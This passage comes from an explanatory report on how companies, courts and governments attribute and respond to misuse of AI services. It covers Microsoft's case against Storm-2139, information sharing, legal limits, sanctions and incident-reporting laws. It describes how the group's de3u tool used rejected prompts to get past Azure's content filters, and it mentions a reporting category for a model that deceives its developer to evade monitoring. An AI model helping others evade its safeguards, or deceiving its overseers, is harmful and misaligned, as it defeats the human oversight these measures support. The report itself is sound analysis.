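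The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many suspensions were wrong. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are attackers. Its software flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, or 900 attackers and 999 innocent customers. Human reviewers clear 95% of the innocent customers, so about 50 lose their accounts along with the 900 attackers. All 50 appeal, as do 300 attackers, who have little to lose by trying. If every appeal were decided correctly, all 50 innocent customers would get their accounts back, but the success rate would be only about 14%. If half of the innocent customers didn't appeal, the rate would fall to about 8%, making the provider look more accurate even though it had made just as many wrongful suspensions. To estimate the real error rate, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody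 appealed.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Cancelling keys does not stop people who can steal more. Microsoft took one such group, which it calls Storm-2139, to court.

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. A group had stolen the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and resold the access. Buyers used a program called de3u, which had a simple menu and sent their requests to Azure through a relay with a stolen key attached. The program also showed which prompts Azure's filters had rejected, which helped the group work out how to get past the filters. According to Microsoft, the users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

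Microsoft did not know who these people were, so in December 2024 it sued ten "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. American courts allow a plaintiff to start this way, collect evidence with the court's help and add the names later. Microsoft also had to explain why the court had power over defendants who mostly seemed to live abroad. It argued that they had chosen to rely on computers in Virginia, since the registries that manage .org and .net domains are there and the relay saved its images at an Amazon address in the state.

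Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes what happened next. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels started guessing who the John Does were. One anonymous post claimed that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked his own first name on coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other.

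In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the option of bringing them again. It was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and elsewhere.

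Microsoft says it got the names through "investigation and discovery" but does not say which clue identified whom. The chat posts and emails would be weak evidence on their own, because the writers wanted somebody else to take the blame. They are more useful as leads to check against other records, such as those showing who controlled the page where the group published its code. The complaint gives only Microsoft's side of the case.

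Members of the group also responded to the suit by posting the personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers online. Microsoft considers the group's reaction a sign that the suit was a powerful deterrent. The suit clearly frightened some members, but other criminals were still selling stolen access to AI in 2026.

A suit of this kind can lead to an injunction even if nobody identifies the defendants. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York made an injunction permanent by default against two defendants whose names it still did not know.

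### Hosts, registrars, platforms, banks and carriers

Storm-2139's traffic passed through companies that could each see part of the operation. Cloudflare carried requests from the relay to Azure, Amazon hosted the address where the images were sent, and the registries kept the domain names working. None of them could easily have known that the keys were stolen. Microsoft could see the keys but not who was behind the relay.

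A hosting company knows who rents a server, how they pay and where they log in from. Attack traffic from the server is enough reason to disconnect it, but the host should copy the disk first. The host should not assume that the renter is the attacker, since someone else may have hacked the server. An innocent renter can appeal with login records or an account of the break-in.

Domain registrars sell web addresses and can see what else the same customer registered. Suspending a domain disables every page and email address under it. That is reasonable for a fake bank's domain, but a bakery whose site hosts one malicious page needs a warning and help. A registrar may want a court order before it takes drastic action. In a case over the malware families Amadey and StealC, Microsoft asked a court to order registrars and registries to hand over or disable the domains and preserve their content.

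A social platform can remove a network once its records show that the accounts work together. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give users at least six months to contest a removal, free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints by software alone, and a user who loses can go to an independent dispute body.

A bank can question the payer, hold the transfer and alert the receiving bank. British banks may delay a payment by up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An account holder can show an invoice or explain where the money came from. But a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities is often not allowed to tell them, so an innocent person may not learn why their account stopped working.

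US rules require telephone carriers to answer a request to trace a call within 24 hours, and carriers that block calls must provide a contact for callers who think the block is a mistake. Eight large US communications companies announced a joint centre for sharing information on cyberattacks, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

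### Sharing between AI companies

The main channel for AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 and have tried it out among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share:

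- flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats to the models, including the people behind them and their technical traces;
- dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and information about security flaws, and that the Forum plans to bring in other AI companies. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, such as to profile attackers or improve detection.

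This agreement covers less than attribution requires. It defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate AI models, which fits Storm-2139 but may not fit a dating scam or a network of fake news sites that uses a model in the ordinary way. It also doesn't include the Chinese developers whose models some attackers also use. Companies can still contact each other directly, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts.

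Newer initiatives have other purposes. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks by mid-September, but on safety in general. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a government group in which AI developers and essential services share software flaws that AI has found. A planned US centre for sharing information about AI security threats, the AI-ISAC, would be closer to what investigators need, but in February 2026 officials were still discussing it and had no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

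### Legal limits on sharing

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions include when the customer consents, when the company needs to protect its rights or property, and when it tells the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life. Providers may share other records, such as names and network addresses, with another company, but they can't freely give them to the government, so a provider may find it easier to give an attacker's network address to a competitor than to the FBI. Congress wrote the law for email and remote storage, and lawyers can argue about how far it covers conversations with an AI model.

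The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It allows companies to share technical signs of a cyber threat with each other and with the government despite other laws, provided they remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists what companies lose without the act, including protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims and limits on how regulators can use the shared information. But the act concerns attacks on computer systems, so it does little for a provider that wants to share evidence about propaganda.

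The act has lapsed twice, from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A further stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that industry groups want Congress to renew the act through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers have more reason to advise against it.

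European data protection law applies to most of the same records, because a network address or a username can identify a person. A company can usually rely on its "legitimate interests" to share them, which under the law include network security and fraud prevention. It must weigh those interests against the customer's, share no more than it needs to, and have a legal basis for sending the data outside Europe. The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences, so a list of malicious server addresses is much easier to share than a file that names a customer as a fraudster.

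### Whether removals work

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented, and some of the operators came back. Stop News, the Russian campaign that resembled a marketing company's work, returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had exposed it. This time its operators also used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

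Other actors turned up at a different provider. In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called A2Z, and Anthropic exposed another the following year. OpenAI could connect the two to the same actor because Anthropic had published its findings. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to research how DeepSeek could automate their phishing, but OpenAI could not tell whether they then used DeepSeek to do it.

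These cases show that a ban often fails to end an operation, but it may still slow one down. If new accounts last d days before the provider finds them, and the operator needs r days to get back, the operator loses this share of its time on the service:

r / (d + r)

An operator that works for 30 days before its accounts are banned, then needs 3 days to return with new ones, loses about 9% of its time. If the provider finds and bans the new accounts after 5 days, the loss rises to 37.5%. Slowing the return to 9 days, for example through identity checks, would raise the loss only to 23%. An operator with a second provider's model ready might lose almost nothing, which is the best argument for providers to share information.

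Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate d and r across the industry. The known cases of operators returning after a ban are also a biased sample. A provider couldn't tell an operator who gave up from one who moved to an open-weight model, so the public cases could make bans look more or less effective than they are.

### Companies as investigators and judges

Critics can fairly object that an AI provider reads its customers' prompts, decides who is guilty and publishes its conclusions, with no independent judge at any stage. The company may also gain from the accusation. Anthropic, for instance, competes with the Chinese developers it accused of training on Claude's answers.

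The objection is weak against cancelling a stolen key, which the owner would want anyway, but stronger against permanent bans, especially as people come to depend on AI for their work. Privacy also matters at every stage. Microsoft lets its reviewers see only prompts that its monitoring has flagged, and they need a manager's approval to open them. This limits casual snooping, though customers have to trust Microsoft to enforce these rules.

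Publicly naming a customer is the hardest step to justify. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft put its allegations before a court, where the defendants could answer them. This check is weaker when defendants don't appear, as Kramer didn't in the civil case over the fake Biden calls. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leave individuals' names out of their reports, which protects people from false accusations but makes the claims harder to check.

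Providers could let an outside reviewer, bound by confidentiality, examine a sample of their cases and publish how often the evidence supported the provider's decision. The reviewer should choose the sample, because a provider would be tempted to pick its strongest cases. Before naming an organisation, a provider could send it the allegations and publish its reply, unless the warning would give an attacker time to destroy evidence.

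## What governments and courts can do

Governments and courts have powers that companies lack, such as forcing third parties to hand over records, seizing property and imprisoning people. Most of these powers apply only within the country's borders. When the attacker is abroad, as is often the case, a measure works only if the attacker depends on something the authorities can reach, such as a domain name, a bank or a home.

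### Warnings, records and seizures

An agency can warn likely victims without asking a court, wherever the attacker is. In May 2025 the FBI warned that somebody was sending texts and AI-generated voice messages that seemed to come from senior US officials. It named no culprit, but advised people to look up the official's number themselves and call back.

Investigators need more legal authority to get more private records from a company. In the United States, a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, network addresses and payment details. Most other account records require a court order, and the contents of messages require a warrant. An American company must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad, so US investigators can use a warrant to get the records of a foreign attacker who uses ChatGPT or Claude. If the attacker uses a service run from China, American police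 have to ask China for help.

In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that US investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts, apparently for the first time. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child-abuse site, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges. The suspect had also let slip personal details, so investigators may not have needed OpenAI's answer. The same method could work for prompts recovered from malware.

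To seize a domain, US investigators must persuade a judge, usually with a sworn statement called an affidavit. The owner can be anywhere, provided the company that manages the domain is in the United States. *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) announced such a seizure on 26 August 2026, against two hacking platforms called QScan and QTRouter. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that a company in Nanjing ran them, mainly for China's Ministry of State Security and army. QScan infected internet-connected devices around the world. QTRouter sent attacks through those devices, so an attack could seem to come from another country or from someone local.

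The seizure put nobody in custody, and the operators can register new domains, but it interrupted their work. The affidavit also gives other investigators a reason to distrust a local address.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, reports that the department first listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the hackers' victims. Two days later it changed the announcement to call them targets, only some of which the hackers had breached, and explained that the edits brought the text into line with the affidavit. Anyone who cites a case like this should read the affidavit, because the agent who swore to it can be punished for lying and a press officer usually can't.

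### Prosecution

Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and in US federal felony cases a grand jury normally has to approve them. If the suspect stays in a country that won't extradite them, an indictment does little more than publicize the allegations and make travel risky for the suspect. Russia does not extradite its own citizens, but they sometimes travel abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Russian hacker faces up to 20 years in prison* describes one who was extradited to the United States over a phishing campaign that allegedly infected 80,000 computers.

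The largest recent AI case did lead to arrests. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, describes charges that prosecutors in New York announced in November 2026 against three men whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. The fraud allegedly worked like this:

1. An accounting employee received an email through an e-signature company, apparently from the chief executive, about a confidential deal.
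2. The employee signed a non-disclosure agreement, which also discouraged them from asking colleagues about it.
3. The "chief executive" referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated. AI supplied the false voices and faces.
4. The employee wired the money to accounts in one of at least nine countries, and the group converted it to cryptocurrency.

A hospital system in Missouri lost $4.8 million this way, and a British financial technology company lost almost $11.6 million. The charges are unproven, and lawyers for one defendant say he had nothing to do with the scheme. The published allegations concern bank accounts, a handwritten script one man read from, and another's boasts about laundering money. They do not depend on identifying the AI model, which matches the pattern in other frauds.

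### Sanctions, accusations and countermeasures

In the United States the Treasury imposes sanctions, while in the EU all member states have to agree to them. A sanction freezes whatever the target owns within the jurisdiction and bars companies there from doing business with it. Banks elsewhere often refuse to deal with the target too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* names ten people and one entity over schemes in which North Koreans get remote jobs under false identities. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that such workers used Claude to invent their backgrounds, pass hiring tests and do the work. Sanctions may barely affect a programmer in Pyongyang, but they can cut off the people who move the wages from the banks and exchanges they need. In December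 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, over an influence operation that used AI to produce articles for a network of fake news sites.

Before governments can issue a joint public attribution, each must be satisfied that it is correct, and all must agree on a text. The attribution has no direct legal effect on the suspect, but it can be a step towards sanctions, and it helps defenders if it comes with technical traces. In December 2025 Canadian and US agencies reported that Chinese state-supported hackers had used malware called Brickstorm against government services and IT companies, and published ways to detect it. The agencies did not say that AI was involved. The Chinese Embassy in Canada (2025) replied that the United States was the real "empire of hackers".

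National governments decide whether to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. These can put pressure on a state even if its hackers are out of reach. Governments rarely announce them, and none seems to have publicly taken one over an AI-enabled attack. They usually prefer acts that are unfriendly but lawful. In December 2025, for example, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over an APT28 attack on German air traffic control and Storm-1516's fake videos before the country's election.

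### Turning a company's finding into evidence

A court can make little use of an AI provider's conclusion that a group is "state-sponsored," but it may be able to use the records behind that conclusion if investigators obtain them properly and can add evidence of their own.

In the imaginary freight-company case, the provider has matched the stolen key and the prompts to a rented server. The FBI could proceed as follows:

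1. It asks the provider to preserve the records. US law then requires the provider to keep them for 90 days, and the FBI can extend this once. Without the request, ordinary deletion might destroy the prompts within a month.
2. It takes the victim's log and the provider's account of the match to a judge, who issues warrants for the prompts and for the server's disk.
3. It compares the three sets of records. If the disk holds the same instruction file, that is independent support, because the provider never had access to the disk. Reading the provider's log again would show only that the provider had described it accurately.
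4. At trial, someone from the provider certifies that the company made the records in the ordinary course of business, and a hash shows that nobody has altered the copy.

If the server is abroad, the second step may require a treaty request, which can take months. The host may have wiped the disk by then, so the FBI should ask its foreign counterpart to preserve the data at once.

Investigators also have to respect the line between private and official searches. The US Constitution limits government searches, so a provider can generally read its customers' prompts under its own terms. But if officials told the provider whom to search, a court might treat it as their agent. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more lenient toward police. By the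 first court's reasoning, police might need a warrant to read a conversation that only a provider's classifier had flagged. The constitutional limits mostly protect people in the United States, since foreigners abroad can seldom rely on them. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises AI developers to expect US and allied governments to want their data to monitor foreign threats.

Intelligence agencies may identify an attacker through a source they can't reveal. Investigators can then try to establish the same fact with evidence they can show in court. For example, if an informant names a server, police can obtain its records from the hosting company. Defence lawyers object that this can hide an unlawful search that produced the original lead. If the secret material matters at trial, a US judge can let prosecutors substitute a summary, provided the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If the judge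 insists on disclosure, prosecutors sometimes drop the charge to protect the source.

### How governments have answered AI companies' accusations

The US government has backed the AI companies most clearly on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The companies had to trace accounts much as they would for an intrusion, although distillation is not an intrusion in the usual sense.

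In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a memo to a House committee, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated the charge in a memo to federal agencies that blamed mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

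CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies, compared with the three Anthropic had named in February. The agencies also listed which American models some of the companies had copied. Moonshot AI alone had allegedly used 18. The agencies thought that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. That puts the state in the middle of Healey's scale, well short of the finding needed to attribute the companies' acts to it.

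This support is valuable but perhaps not fully independent. Details such as which versions of Claude a company queried would most naturally come from Anthropic, so the agencies may have been repeating some of them. The agencies also had little to enforce. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that distillation is not obviously illegal. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the agencies' recommendations, which were for AI developers to improve detection, change how they respond to suspect requests, and share more with each other.

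China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's AI to self-reliance. According to The Next Web, the ministry addressed none of the specific claims about the six companies. The Associated Press (2026) reported another reply, that distillation is common practice and that Washington was showing "anxiety and double standards". That is a reasonable argument about whether distillation is wrong, but it doesn't establish who did it.

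Anthropic notified the authorities about GTG-1002, but no US intelligence agency publicly confirmed its attribution in the weeks after publication. The agencies may have disagreed, had nothing to add or not wanted to reveal what they knew. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) reports that a Chinese spokesman said he was not familiar with Anthropic's report and objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic had indeed published little evidence. A month earlier, though, a Chinese ministry had accused the NSA of attacking China's national time service and said it had evidence, but did not provide it in its post, according to Fortune (2025).

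### What AI developers must report

Developers have published most of the cases of customer misuse voluntarily. New laws require them to report some incidents but aim mainly at catastrophes.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or injury;
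- harm from a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Customer misuse can count only under the second kind, and only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

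GTG-1002 would not qualify, because people approved the important steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The Arup fraud would not qualify either. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough, but a developer would have to report it only if its model had materially contributed to the loss while acting without meaningful oversight. The evidence so far doesn't show that. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have to report it only if it was the fourth kind of incident, which depends partly on whether the deception happened outside a test meant to provoke it.

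New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but shortens the deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The harm can be indirect, so an attack by a customer probably counts if the model contributed to it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets reporting deadlines in days.

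| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty began | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious breaches of the model's security, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
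| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline in the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Customer misuse | Only in a catastrophe | Only in a catastrophe | Probably, if it causes serious harm |

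California's and New York's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers must also report. Both states keep the reports confidential but can pass them to other authorities, so a report might reach federal investigators without reaching other victims. In Europe, the AI Office has enforcement powers and a very small team, according to The Next Web.

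None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to report an ordinary espionage campaign, a romance scam or a network of fake news sites. OpenAI and Anthropic could probably stop publishing such cases without breaking any of these laws.

### Who does this work now

The United States used to have several offices that investigated or exposed foreign influence operations. It closed or cut most of them within a year:

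- In December 2024 Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse. The department closed its smaller successor in April 2025.
- In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force.
- Around the same time, CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave.
- In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced that the Foreign Malign Influence Center would shrink and its core work would move elsewhere in the office.

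The administration argued that such offices duplicated other work or had helped to censor Americans. Critics replied that foreign governments would face less scrutiny. No single public body took over their work. US agencies still attribute intrusions and thefts, as they did with QTRouter in August 2026 and the Binance theft that October. They may also still investigate propaganda in secret, but when OpenAI describes a Russian influence operation, readers are now less likely to find a US government report to compare it with.

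European governments publish more of this work. France has VIGINUM, and Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022. The EU's diplomatic service publishes annual reports on foreign information manipulation, which sort channels by how close they are to a state, from official accounts to outlets that only behave as if aligned with it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to bring national efforts together. All of these bodies depend on the prompts and account records that American companies choose to share.

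### Effects on attackers

The best measurements of how police and court action affects attacks concern "booters", websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Researchers can count these attacks, which is rarely possible with espionage. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical model to compare five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of many sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

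Later operations had a weaker effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. Attacks fell by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most. The second wave barely changed the number of attacks, though some operators left the business.

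Booter owners sell to the public, so they suffer when customers can't find them or become nervous, but a spy agency has no such customers. The evidence about states is much thinner and comes mostly from security companies. Mandiant exposed APT1 in 2013 and then compared the group's activity with earlier years. It found that exposure disrupted APT1, but that the group returned to its usual level of activity after roughly five months.

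In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers, and in 2015 the two countries' presidents agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups with suspected links to China for *Red Line Drawn* (2016) and found that successful intrusions had been falling since mid-2014. The timing fits the indictment better than the agreement. But China was also reorganising its army and pursuing corrupt officials, and FireEye had no comparison group to separate these causes. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would reduce the number of intrusions FireEye detected.

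Sanctions have changed behaviour, though not always as governments intended. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) examined blockchain records of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin. North Korean thieves had used the service, and the United States sanctioned it in 2022. After that, the number of transactions and the variety of users fell and stayed lower, but the net flow of money into the service later recovered.

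After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian criminal group Evil Corp in 2019, American victims could no longer lawfully pay it a ransom. Security companies then saw the group repeatedly rename its ransomware, and in 2022 Mandiant reported that hackers with links to the group had switched to LockBit, which many other criminals also used. An analyst who counted attacks by the name of the ransomware might have wrongly concluded that the sanctions had stopped Evil Corp.
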